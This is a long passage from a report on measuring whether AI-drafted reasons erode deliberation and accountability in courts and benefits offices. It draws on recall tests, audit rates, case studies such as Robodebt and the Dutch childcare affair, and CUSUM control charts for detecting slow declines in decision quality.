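Two common measures of such text are repetition and specificity. To measure repetition, the office removes standard notices and quotations from the law, then calculates what share of a decision's eight-word sequences also appear in other recent decisions. A high share suggests that staff are copying from templates, but it can also mean that many cases are alike. To measure specificity, the office counts the facts about the case that would not fit most other cases. This count is meant to show whether the writer engaged with the file, but a writer can list many facts that had no bearing on the result.

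Once AI drafts the reasons, both measures can improve while people think less. Suppose a benefits officer is deciding whether an applicant's income is over the limit. That depends on whether the $300 a month she gets from her brother is a gift, which counts as income, or a loan, which does not. The officer phones her, learns that she has never repaid anything, and writes a refusal of three sentences and a standard paragraph. Two years later, the AI drafts the refusal for a very similar application, and the officer reads the first paragraph and signs.

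| | Officer writes the reasons | AI drafts the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 90 words | 310 words |
| Facts specific to the applicant | 3 | 11 |
| Objections discussed | 1 | 3 |
| Text repeated from other decisions | 45% | 5% |
| Time spent on the evidence | 14 minutes | 1 minute |
| Officer can say why the payments were not a loan | Yes | No |

An auditor who saw only the first four rows would conclude that the officer had become more thoughtful.

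Parts of this pattern have appeared in real offices. In the study by Kashiouris and colleagues, 9.4% of AI-assisted notes contained text copied from earlier notes, compared with 18.3% of ordinary ones. But the same clinicians spent about as long editing both kinds, so the lower rate of copying isn't evidence that they took more care. A doctor in *Editing with AI* complained that with AI, "a short answer becomes a long answer."

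The largest study of AI in judges' work found less change in the text. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to groups with and without JudgeGPT, a chatbot that can search Pakistani statutes and case law. Opinions by judges with access contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-written, although the difference could have been chance for the group trained to use the tool. Access did not make opinions detectably longer or harder to read, and it did not significantly reduce the number of legal arguments. Districts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases, and appeals per resolved case did not increase.

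The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that each judge had written before and after the trial began. It picked the later opinions about 59% of the time for the trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The judges had submitted the opinions themselves, so they may have chosen their better ones.

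These results are encouraging about the quality of the documents, but nobody measured how much the judges deliberated. The chat logs offer some indirect evidence. In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked the AI to do a substantive part of the job, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from them. In another fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help putting it into words. An office with similar logs could track how these shares change over the years, but it would have to allow for people who form their own view before asking the AI for a second opinion.

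### Disagreement and questions

Recorded disagreement can show that members of a group considered more than one answer. Minutes are a poor source because they often leave out objections that the group resolved. A better source is a provisional decision and a reason that each member writes down before the discussion. The office can then calculate how often members disagreed at the start, and how often somebody changed their mind and could say why.

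Disagreement can fall even when deliberation does not. The Colombian committees reached agreement more often but spent longer on each case. Members may agree from the start only because they have all seen the same AI recommendation. If the office starts rewarding recorded objections, members can easily ask an AI to write some.

Questions to the parties are harder to fake because somebody has to answer them. Patient Care Online (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who wrote to her doctor about persistent nausea. An AI draft suggested changing her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The physician had thought of another explanation and saw that the answer could change the advice. The researchers found that AI drafts often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, so staff who accept drafts unchanged may ask fewer too.

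To measure this, an office can count the questions asked per case whose answers were not already in the file, and calculate how often an answer changed the provisional decision or appeared in the reasons. The count will also fall if a better application form collects the answers in advance, so the office should note when its forms change. An AI can write questions too, so a long list may not be evidence that anyone deliberated.

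### Judges and the people who write for them

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who responded (22.3%), 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4%, or six judges, did so daily. Legal research was the most common use, and 1.8% said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases.

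Sampling error alone means the 61.6% could be anywhere from about 53% to 71%, and the judges who didn't reply may differ from those who did. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used specific AI tools at work but later choosing "I don't use AI in my work." Some judges didn't know whether their staff used AI. The survey is a useful starting point for tracking AI use in federal courts, but it did not measure deliberation.

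Jaitley and colleagues also found that judges generally reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves. One of the two exceptions was preparing questions for a hearing, so a court that counts questions from the bench may partly be counting the AI's. (The other was making decisions, which very few judges reported.)

Two federal judges withdrew opinions in 2025 after their staff used AI. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, an order by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi referred to parties, allegations and declarations that did not exist. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the case record. An opinion by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey contained fake quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases, after an intern used ChatGPT for research without permission. Both judges said that early drafts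 went out without the usual review. Litigants noticed the errors. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Neals later adopted a written policy banning generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

These two incidents don't establish a trend. That would require knowing how many opinions judges had issued with AI help and how often similar mistakes occurred in earlier years. The incidents do show that an auditor must check specific facts against the file, because an auditor who only counted them would have given credit for the invented declarations and quotations.

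Long before AI, judges signed text that other people had drafted, and a judge can deliberate thoroughly over someone else's draft. A court spokesman made a similar comparison when Los Angeles began a pilot in which AI drafts rulings for about six civil judges, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). But the software can use samples of a judge's writing, so the style of a ruling may no longer show who wrote it. The court also requires judges to review and edit every draft, so an edited draft shows little beyond compliance. Text measures should remain more useful in Québec, where the Superior Court ran a 98-day pilot with 22 volunteer judges. The AI assistants there could translate or revise a text but were not allowed to draft judgments or interpret the law, according to the court's *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results*.

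### Asking the decision-maker without the file

Whoever wrote the reasons, the person who signed them should be able to explain the decision. In a recall-and-explain test, an interviewer picks a random decision from the previous day and gives the decision-maker the party's name and a one-line description of the case, but not the file, the written reasons or any AI. The interviewer then asks three questions:

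- What was the main reason for the decision?
- What was the best argument against it?
- What would have changed the result?

A colleague scores the answers after reading the file, without knowing whether AI drafted the reasons. In the benefits example, a good answer to the last question would be "proof that she had been paying her brother back". "A lower income" would get no points, because it applies to every refusal on income grounds. A second colleague should independently score some of the interviews to check that the scoring is consistent.

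Asking people whether they understood a case is not enough to measure their understanding. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), non-experts read court judgments with an AI tool. They finished faster and felt they understood the decisions better, but their comprehension test scores were not reliably different.

The recall test may measure memory rather than deliberation. An officer who decides thirty cases a day may have deliberated about each and forgotten most of them by morning. The office should therefore keep the same delay between decision and test every year and add a neutral question, such as how many people live in the applicant's household. If officers remember such facts as well as before but can no longer give the best counterargument, poor memory is an unlikely explanation. Both kinds of answer may get worse if the AI has let officers decide twice as many cases a day.

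People can also repeat the AI's draft or invent a sensible reason on the spot. To guard against repetition, the interviewer can ask a follow-up question that changes one fact, such as "What if she had repaid him twice?" The draft is unlikely to contain the answer, so the officer has to understand why repayment mattered. Invented reasons are harder to guard against, because a clever person can construct an argument they never considered at the time. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. The office can also check whether people who score well catch more seeded errors. If they don't, the test is probably measuring how well they talk.

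Staff who expect to be questioned may think harder, much as the Colombian committees decided more cases when they knew they would be scored. That would be welcome, but it would distort comparisons with years without interviews. The interviews should therefore begin before the institution adopts AI, and every decision should have the same chance of being selected.

The test takes fairly little staff time. If signers can adequately explain 80% of their decisions at first, detecting a fall to 70% takes about 290 interviews in each period, with the same error risks as in the earlier sample-size calculations. If each interview and its scoring take half an hour of staff time, that is about 145 hours per period.

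Courts need a different arrangement, because an administrator who questions judges about open cases could threaten their independence. A fellow judge could instead ask about closed cases, which would delay the interviews only slightly, and report results for the whole court without naming anyone. For a committee, the interviewer should question each member separately. If four people signed a decision and only one can say what the argument against it was, the committee probably did not deliberate as a group, even if its minutes record many objections.

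## Measuring accountability: evidence from public administration

A caseworker may be able to explain a decision well but have no power to change it, and the applicant may never find out whom to ask. An office therefore has to test accountability separately from deliberation. For a random sample of files, it can check whether it can name someone who decided, whether that person can explain the decision, and whether the affected person can get the decision corrected if it is wrong.

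Much of the evidence comes from public administration, where inquiries and auditors have published detailed records of who knew what, and when.

### Turning the questions into rates

Each question gives a rate that an auditor can calculate:

naming rate = decisions with a named person who could have decided otherwise / all sampled decisions

explanation rate = decisions that this person can explain / all sampled decisions

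correction rate = wrong decisions corrected within six months / all wrong decisions in the sample

A signed decision should count toward the naming rate only if the case log shows that the signer opened the file before the decision took effect and had the authority to change it.

For the explanation rate, the named person may consult the file, unlike in the recall-and-explain test, because the rate measures what the institution can tell an applicant. A good explanation gives the facts and the rule in enough detail for the applicant to point out an error in either, which "The system flagged you" does not do. A decision without a named person counts as unexplained, since otherwise the office could raise its explanation rate by naming fewer people.

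Measuring the correction rate requires blind re-decisions to identify which decisions were wrong. Suppose an office samples 300 refusals. It can name a decision-maker for 285 of them (95%), and those people can explain 240 of the 300 (80%). Re-deciders find that 30 refusals were wrong. Of the applicants affected, 12 complained and 6 got the decision corrected, so the correction rate is 20%. An office that looked only at complaints would see that half of the justified ones succeeded, and might be satisfied. With only 30 wrong decisions, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%, so detecting a trend requires a larger sample or several years of data. Errors in the applicant's favour need a separate count, because hardly anyone complains about them.

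### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began recovering supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The scheme, now known as Robodebt, relied heavily on income averaging. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits. Averaging spreads that income over all 26 fortnights of the year, so the person seems to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while unemployed and to owe some of the benefits back. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

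Software issued the debt notices automatically. According to extracts from the Commission's report published on Self-Employed Australia's website, the aim was to reduce, and preferably remove, human involvement in the department. An audit in the first year would probably have found a very low naming rate.

Officials noticed the legal problem before the scheme began, but it still went ahead. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that a second department, Social Services, received advice in November 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time. But The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes a January 2015 email in which a Social Services manager told Human Services that his department did not support the proposal.

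The tribunal that hears welfare appeals noticed next, and from 2016 it made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging. On 8 March 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. At least 424 tribunal cases went against averaging, according to a minister's account in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The department did not appeal or change its method. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the case would have become public. The government announced refunds in May 2020, more than three years after Carney's first decision.

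The department could have seen the pattern in records it already had. The tribunal made about 13,000 decisions a year, so 424 rulings were less than 1% of its output over four years and would hardly have changed the overall reversal rate. Counting rulings by legal reason would have shown the same objection hundreds of times. The manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read every decision. That is about 33 decisions per employee a year, and a few people could have sorted them by reason.

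Very few people appealed. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Comparing the 424 cases with the 381,000 people gives about 0.1%. Either way, at most about one case in a thousand reached the people identifying the error.

Robodebt shows how long an office can repeat an error after its own appeal system has found it. It was not a slow decline, because the method was unlawful from the first day.

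The Robodebt case also shows that responsibility is harder to assign at more senior levels. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government said that ministers of the former government bear ultimate responsibility. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated whether certain people had acted corruptly in specific events between 2015 and 2018. AAP reports that it cleared the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who said he had relied on incorrect departmental advice. More than ten years after the scheme's launch, the people involved still disagreed about who was responsible.

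Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) describes an investigation of a later, smaller failure in the system that checks whether Australian jobseekers attend appointments and look for work. Because of an IT error, the system automatically and unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people made the harmful decisions, but few could have justified what they had done. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), describes how the tax administration reclaimed a whole year's childcare allowance if parents had missed part of their required contribution to childcare costs or a signature was missing. In 2009 the state's own lawyer argued for judging each case on its merits and reclaiming less. The administration chose the strict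 approach, which he had called only "arguable".

After a fraud scandal in 2013, the administration checked more applications. A self-learning model helped select them, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. In 2014 the administration stopped payments to 232 families who used the same childminder centre. It did not tell them which documents were missing and left some objections unanswered for two years.

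NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings about the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010. In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs called full repayment a severe penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules. Victims began writing to the minister that December.

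The 232 families' case moved very slowly. Their lawyer complained repeatedly, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation in November 2016. In March 2017 an internal adviser, Ms Palmen, wrote that the administration had acted reprehensibly and should offer compensation. The managers discussed only the process, and nobody filed her memo with the minutes, although it should have been included. The Ombudsman reported in August. A month later, the responsible state secretary told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary harm, an answer he later called "idiotic". He and his successor regarded the case as isolated and already dealt with. By late December 2019, 280 of the 287 affected parents had received compensation.

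The inquiry also reports what amounts to an explanation rate. Between 2012 and 2019, the administration labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. A random check in 2020 found that 94% of the labels were unjustified, because the file contained no proper reason, there was no clear evidence, or nobody had told the parents the grounds. The check used the 2020 criteria, which may have been stricter than earlier ones. Still, a missing reason would have been just as easy to find in 2013, and a sample of 50 files would have been enough to reveal a problem of that size. Managers instead received reports about volumes and targets.

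Court results would have been a misleading measure of the administration's decisions. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the strict approach until October 2019, so parents who appealed often lost. A low reversal rate therefore meant that the administration and the court agreed, but both were later found to have failed the parents. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, concludes that the judiciary did not protect people and that the underlying patterns persist.

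### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Polish labour offices used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the software assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

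Since a counsellor conducted every interview, the office could always have named someone responsible for a decision. But HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. A counsellor who disagreed with the software therefore had little power to overrule it. A log showing hardly any changes would reflect the rules as well as the counsellors' judgment.

People also had trouble finding out what to challenge. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the standard answers to stop people from manipulating the result. The worry about manipulation is reasonable, but people who can't see the recorded answers can't point out that the counsellor ticked the wrong one.

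The system confused counsellors and the unemployed from the start. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, later studied it using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal. The offices had those statistics all along, so the ministry could have compared how often each office changed a profile.

### Which lessons apply to current AI

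These systems were mostly simple rules or scores, and the Dutch model that learned from examples only selected applications for people to check. None drafted a decision or produced arguments for one, so they are poor evidence of how staff respond to a persuasive AI.

The administrative failures could happen with any technology. An office can leave the reason for a decision unrecorded, or correct an error only for people who appeal, whether the recommendation comes from a spreadsheet or a language model.

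Current AI makes two of the rates harder to use. Averaging was unlawful for the same reason every time, so a single ruling could have exposed the whole scheme, but a learned model may be wrong about one applicant and right about the next, and its errors may change with each update. To find other people affected by the same error, the office needs stored recommendations and model versions, the same kind of records that made it possible to study the Allegheny fault. The explanation rate is also easier to inflate, because a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. An auditor should check that the reason was on file before anyone asked for it.

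### When fewer people appeal

Offices shouldn't treat a falling appeal rate as good news, though many do. An invented example shows why. An office refuses 10,000 applications a year, and the appeal body always decides correctly.

| | At first | Better decisions | People give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrong refusals appealed | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of right refusals appealed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
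| Appeals | 850 | 675 | 650 |
| Appeal rate | 8.5% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 47% | 30% | 31% |
| Wrong refusals never corrected | 600 | 300 | 800 |

The last two columns have almost the same appeal rate and success rate, but in one the office has halved its errors and in the other 200 more people than before are left with a wrong refusal. The columns can match this closely if the people with the best cases are the most likely to give up, for instance because they are ill or in debt. If everyone became half as likely to appeal, the success rate would stay at 47%. So fewer appeals with a steady success rate suggests that people are giving up, but a falling success rate doesn't rule it out.

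The share of successful appeals can also change because the appeal body changes. In 2002 the US Board of Immigration Appeals began issuing thousands of decisions by a single member, most of them without an opinion, to clear a backlog. Reentry Net's *Research and Policy Library* summarises a study for the American Bar Association which found that the share of successful appeals fell from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10. An immigration office that concluded from this fall that its own decisions had improved would probably have been wrong.

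Challenges can also move from formal appeals to other channels. Since 2019, American veterans who disagree with a benefits decision have had several ways to contest it, including a supplemental claim with new evidence. CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, reports that supplemental claims rose from 50,102 in 2019 to 685,669 in 2025, and that about half of them succeeded at least in part. Part of the increase came from a 2022 law that opened the system to millions of claims about toxic exposure. But a count of formal appeals alone would have missed hundreds of thousands of people contesting decisions. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that pending requests for another type of review have doubled while the Department of Veterans Affairs has been cutting its backlog of claims.

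An office should therefore count challenges across every route by which people can contest a decision, and record why each successful one succeeded. It should also ask a random sample of refused applicants who did not appeal why they didn't, since some may have agreed with the decision and others may have been put off by the form.

### An agency that graded itself

An internal quality score is supposed to cover the cases that never reach a court. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals about disability and other benefits, is one of the few places where such a score can be checked. Since 1998, a team of its attorneys has reviewed a random sample of draft decisions and sent the judge a memo about any errors. The Board publishes the share of drafts without errors as its accuracy rate, which was between 91% and 95% for over a decade. Veterans who lose can go to an independent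 court, so researchers could compare the court's rulings with the team's reviews.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the review prevented errors. The Board chose drafts for review at random, so if the review prevented errors, the court should have sent back a smaller share of the reviewed cases than of the unreviewed ones. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

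Two of the researchers report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of errors. For the same decisions, the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate.

The three-quarters figure is less damning than it sounds. If veterans appealed 5 of every 100 decisions, the court sent 4 back, and the other 96 were all sound, an accuracy rate of 96% would be correct. Comparing the reviewers' and the court's findings on the same decisions provides much stronger evidence, because both were looking at the same text. It also helps explain why the review had so little effect, since the reviewers couldn't prevent errors they didn't find.

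The Board and the court also applied different standards. Board officials say in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony, that their reviewers respect the judges' discretion and look only for "undebatable" errors. About three-quarters of the court's recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations, a type of error that is easier to debate. The Board also points out that the court rarely reverses the result itself. That is a fair defence of the Board's outcomes, but a veteran who receives an inadequate explanation has good reason to complain about accountability.

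Incentives probably mattered as well, because every error the reviewers recorded lowered a figure that the Board presented to Congress. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes from interviews and internal documents that the programme served to reassure Congress. David Ames used to run the review office, so he knew it well, though he also had his own reform to propose.

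Counting different errors can raise or lower the score. GAO found in 2002 that the Board was understating its accuracy because it counted formatting mistakes that would not have made the court send a case back. Without them, the score for 2001 would have been 92%. Yet according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits*, the court was by then granting benefits or sending cases back in more than half of the appeals against the Board's denials.

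The score also seems to have been insensitive to pressure. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and still reported 94% accuracy. One judge told the researchers that he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* reports that about 100 of the Board's attorneys had already sent Congress a statement of lost confidence in 2017. None of this measures how far quality fell, if it did. But if an office adopts AI to decide 62% more cases and its quality score doesn't change, officials should be suspicious of the score.

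Some of the problems persisted. Curda reports that the Board gave itself an accuracy rate of 91.9% for one main group of cases in 2022, while the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of appealed cases between 2019 and 2022. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years examined, and one official calculated the rate without anyone checking the work. The Board also did not track whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions went out. GAO recommended studying whether judges decided similar cases consistently, but the Board disagreed with the recommendation.

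Any institution that grades itself can run a similar check. It takes decisions that both its own reviewers and an outside body have examined, and calculates what share of the errors found by the outside body were also found by its own reviewers. If that share is low, a high internal score is weak evidence that the decisions are good. The institution should also leave a random group of decisions unreviewed, as the Board did, because otherwise it can't tell whether the review improves decisions. People whose budget or reputation depends on the score should not decide what counts as an error.

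### Re-deciding the cases that nobody appealed

Courts see only the decisions that people contest, so an office has to examine the others itself. The best way is to decide a random sample of the unappealed cases again, without seeing the original decisions.

American states already draw random samples of their decisions on unemployment benefits every quarter. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2019) describes two ways to do it. A state can shuffle the file by computer and take as many records as it needs from the top. Or it can divide the number of records by the sample size to get an interval, pick a random starting point within the first interval, and take one record per interval from there. For a sample of 400 from about 9,300 refusals, that means taking every 23rd refusal.

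In the earlier example, such a sample would show whether decisions had improved or people had given up appealing. If decisions have improved, about 3.2% of the unappealed refusals are wrong, so a sample of 400 should contain about 13 errors. If people have given up, 8.6% are wrong, and the sample should contain about 34. The 95% intervals, roughly 1.5% to 5% and 6% to 11%, do not overlap. At 20 minutes a case, the first reading takes about 133 hours. Re-deciders who are right 90% of the time would disagree with the original decision in about 50 cases if decisions have improved and 67 if people have given up. Most of these disagreements would come from the re-deciders' own mistakes, so a third person has to settle each one.

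It matters who re-decides the cases. A Robodebt official who followed the department's instructions would have averaged the income again and confirmed the debt, and a Dutch tax official would have reclaimed the full allowance again. At least part of the sample should therefore go to outsiders, such as former tribunal members, who apply the law rather than the office's manual. In the Netherlands even the highest court had accepted the strict approach, so the outsiders should also be free to report a result that seems lawful but grossly unfair.

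The file may not contain evidence of the error. If parents were never told which document was missing, they could hardly have sent it, and a careful reviewer deciding the case again would find an incomplete application and agree with the refusal. For perhaps 50 of the 400 cases, someone should telephone the applicant and ask what the office didn't know.

The office then has to correct every wrong refusal it finds, even if the person never complained. It should leave those corrections out of the correction rate, because that rate is meant to show whether people can get a mistake corrected when no auditor picks their file.

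## Telling a slow decline from chance variation

When colleagues re-decide a sample of an office's cases every month, the error rate they find varies even if the staff are deciding as well as before. If 12% of the office's decisions are wrong and colleagues re-decide 100 cases a month, they will find between 6 and 18 errors in about 95% of months. Nobody can tell from a single month with 17 errors whether the staff have got worse or the sample was unlucky.

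Many organisations do not allow for chance variation when they track their performance. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 1,488 charts that 30 English hospital boards used to follow their performance. Only 6% of the charts showed how much variation to expect from chance.

### Why yearly averages and monthly limits are slow

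With 1,200 cases a year, the yearly error rate is fairly precise. If nothing has changed, it will almost never exceed 14.8%, three standard deviations above the baseline of 12%. But suppose the true rate jumps to 16% on 1 July. That calendar year's average will be about 14%, which probably won't raise an alarm, so the office has to wait for the next year's figure, 18 months after the change.

Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, got different results from two analyses of the same 3,983 heart operations. When they compared calendar years, allowing for how ill the patients were, they found no significant change in the death rate. But their running chart crossed its warning limit twice, according to Woodall (2006) in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*. Woodall also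 points out that the limits made no allowance for checking after every operation, so a crossing could have been due to chance.

The usual alternative is an alarm limit for each month, set three standard deviations above the baseline (a three-sigma limit). With 100 cases a month and a 12% error rate, one standard deviation is 3.25 errors, so the limit is 21.75 and the alarm sounds at 22 errors. If the true error rate stays at 12%, this happens by chance about once in 24 years. If the rate rises to 16%, the chance of an alarm is still only about 7% each month, and the average wait is 14 months. The method is slow because each month is checked on its own. Four months in a row with 17 to 20 errors would be very unlikely at a true rate of 12%, but none of them would set off the alarm.

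Extra rules can detect a decline that the three-sigma limit misses. Neuburger and colleagues give the example of a hospital with about 30 bowel cancer operations a month and a baseline death rate of 3%. Its monthly death rate never crossed the three-sigma limit in 16 months, but a rule based on eight consecutive months above the baseline raised an alarm in month 13. A CUSUM chart, the kind of running total that the Japanese colonoscopy researchers used, raised one in month 9.

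### How a CUSUM chart works

The office first chooses the smallest rise it wants to detect quickly, here from 12% to 16%. For each re-decided case, it then asks how much more likely the result would be at the higher rate than at the lower one. An error is 0.16/0.12 = 1.33 times as likely, and a correct decision is 0.84/0.88 = 0.955 times as likely. The chart uses the logarithms of these ratios as weights, so that evidence from many cases can be added up:

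error: ln(0.16/0.12) = +0.288

correct decision: ln(0.84/0.88) = −0.047

After each case, the office adds the weight to the running total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + weight)

An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, in this case 5.

The reset at zero prevents good results from hiding later bad ones. Without it, a team with three excellent years could build up so much credit that only a long run of errors would use it up. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons with a 10% death rate and added six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At patient 100, the chart with the reset was above its limit in every simulation, while a popular chart without one, which plots expected minus actual deaths, was beyond its limit in 32%.

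The table shows the total over eight invented months. To keep the arithmetic short, it applies the reset only at the end of each month.

| Month | Errors in 100 cases | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 17 | +1.03 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 15 | +0.36 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 19 | +1.70 | 3.12 |
| 6 | 14 | +0.03 | 3.14 |
| 7 | 18 | +1.36 | 4.51 |
| 8 | 17 | +1.03 | 5.54 |

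The alarm sounds in month 8, although no month came close to 22 errors.

How long the office should expect to wait depends on how fast the total moves. At an error rate of 16%, it rises by an average of 0.00695 per case. At 12%, it would fall by an average of 0.00642 if there were no reset. Good approximations for the average number of cases before an alarm are:

after a rise to 16%: (5.1 − 1 + e^−5.1) / 0.00695 ≈ 590 cases

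false alarm at 12%: (e^5.1 − 5.1 − 1) / 0.00642 ≈ 24,600 cases

The formulas use 5.1 instead of 5 because an error usually carries the total a little past the threshold. At 100 cases a month, the chart detects the rise after about 6 months on average and gives a false alarm about once in 20 years. The three-sigma limit takes 14 months and gives a false alarm about once in 24 years. Raising the CUSUM threshold to about 5.2 would match that false alarm rate, and the chart would still detect the rise in about 6 months.

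The CUSUM has a smaller advantage over the monthly chart if the monthly chart has extra rules. When Neuburger and colleagues set both kinds of chart to give a false alarm about once in 10,000 patients, the monthly chart detected a rise from 10% to 15% after 400 patients and the CUSUM detected it after 330.

Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, studied how often urologists ordered bone scans that the guidelines advised against, which is closer to office decisions. They simulated a practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter whose rate of unnecessary scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%. A chart of quarterly rates took 23 quarters, nearly six years, to detect the rise. A case-by-case CUSUM took 6.7 quarters, and a moving average that gives recent results more weight took 5.5. The researchers also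 thought doctors would find the moving average easier to read, because it shows an error rate rather than an abstract score. Neuburger and colleagues generally found the CUSUM faster than the moving average, so which is faster probably depends on the settings, but both are much better than comparing one quarter at a time.

### When the decline is gradual

A gradual rise is harder to detect than a sudden one. If the error rate climbs evenly from 12% to 16% over two years and then stays there, the same CUSUM chart takes about 18 months on average to detect the change, compared with 6 for the sudden rise. The three-sigma limit takes about 28 months.

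Most of the delay comes from the early months, when the decline is still small. The total tends to fall while the error rate is below 13.9%, and the rate takes almost a year to reach that level. By the time of an average alarm, the error rate is about 15%.

The office can design the chart to detect a smaller rise, but this doesn't help much if there are few cases. In another of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5% at the hundredth patient. A chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death was above its limit at patient 200 in 12% of runs, and one designed for the actual rise would have signalled in 15%. Re-deciding more cases helps more, because the wait depends mainly on the number of cases. If the office re-decided 200 cases a month instead of 100, it would detect the sudden rise in about 3 months.

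### Allowing for harder cases

A CUSUM chart can't show whether the staff have got worse or the cases have got harder. Suppose staff get 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones wrong, and 28% of cases are hard. The overall error rate is then 12%. If a new law raises the share of hard cases to 44%, the error rate rises to 16% although nobody's judgment has changed, and the alarm will sound after about 6 months.

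Risk adjustment fixes this by giving each case its own expected error rate, p. The weights become:

error: ln(R / (1 − p + R × p))

correct decision: ln(1 / (1 − p + R × p))

R is the factor by which the odds of an error rise in the decline the office wants to detect. A rise in the error rate from 12% to 16% raises the odds from 0.136 to 0.190, so R is about 1.4. An error adds 0.315 to the chart's total on an easy case and 0.222 on a hard one. A correct decision subtracts 0.020 on an easy case and 0.112 on a hard one. When more hard cases arrive, the extra errors no longer push the total up, because the scoring already accounts for the higher error rate on hard cases.

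The office can estimate the expected rates by fitting a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to cases from the baseline period. The model might predict errors from the type of case, the number of pages and the number of disputed points. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a software package that can then draw the adjusted chart.

A model that predicts errors should use only facts that neither the staff nor the AI can influence, such as what the applicant originally submitted. If caseworkers stop telephoning applicants, for example, the files get thinner. A model that predicts more errors in thin files will then count the extra errors as expected, which hides the decline the office is looking for. The AI's own score is also a bad predictor, because an update can change it overnight.

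Even a good model leaves some differences unexplained, so results vary more than the formulas assume. If the variance of the monthly figures is twice the assumed value, false alarms in the example rise from one every 20 years to roughly one every two or three. It is therefore worth comparing the actual variance in the baseline period with the variance expected from chance, and raising the threshold if the actual variance is larger.

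### The baseline has to stay fixed

Updating the baseline every year with the latest figures can hide a slow decline. Suppose the error rate rises by half a percentage point a year. With a fixed baseline of 12%, the chart in the example takes between three and four years to signal. If the office instead resets the baseline each January to the previous year's average, the current rate is never more than about three-quarters of a point above the baseline. The chart then takes about nine years on average to signal, by which time more than 16% of decisions are wrong.

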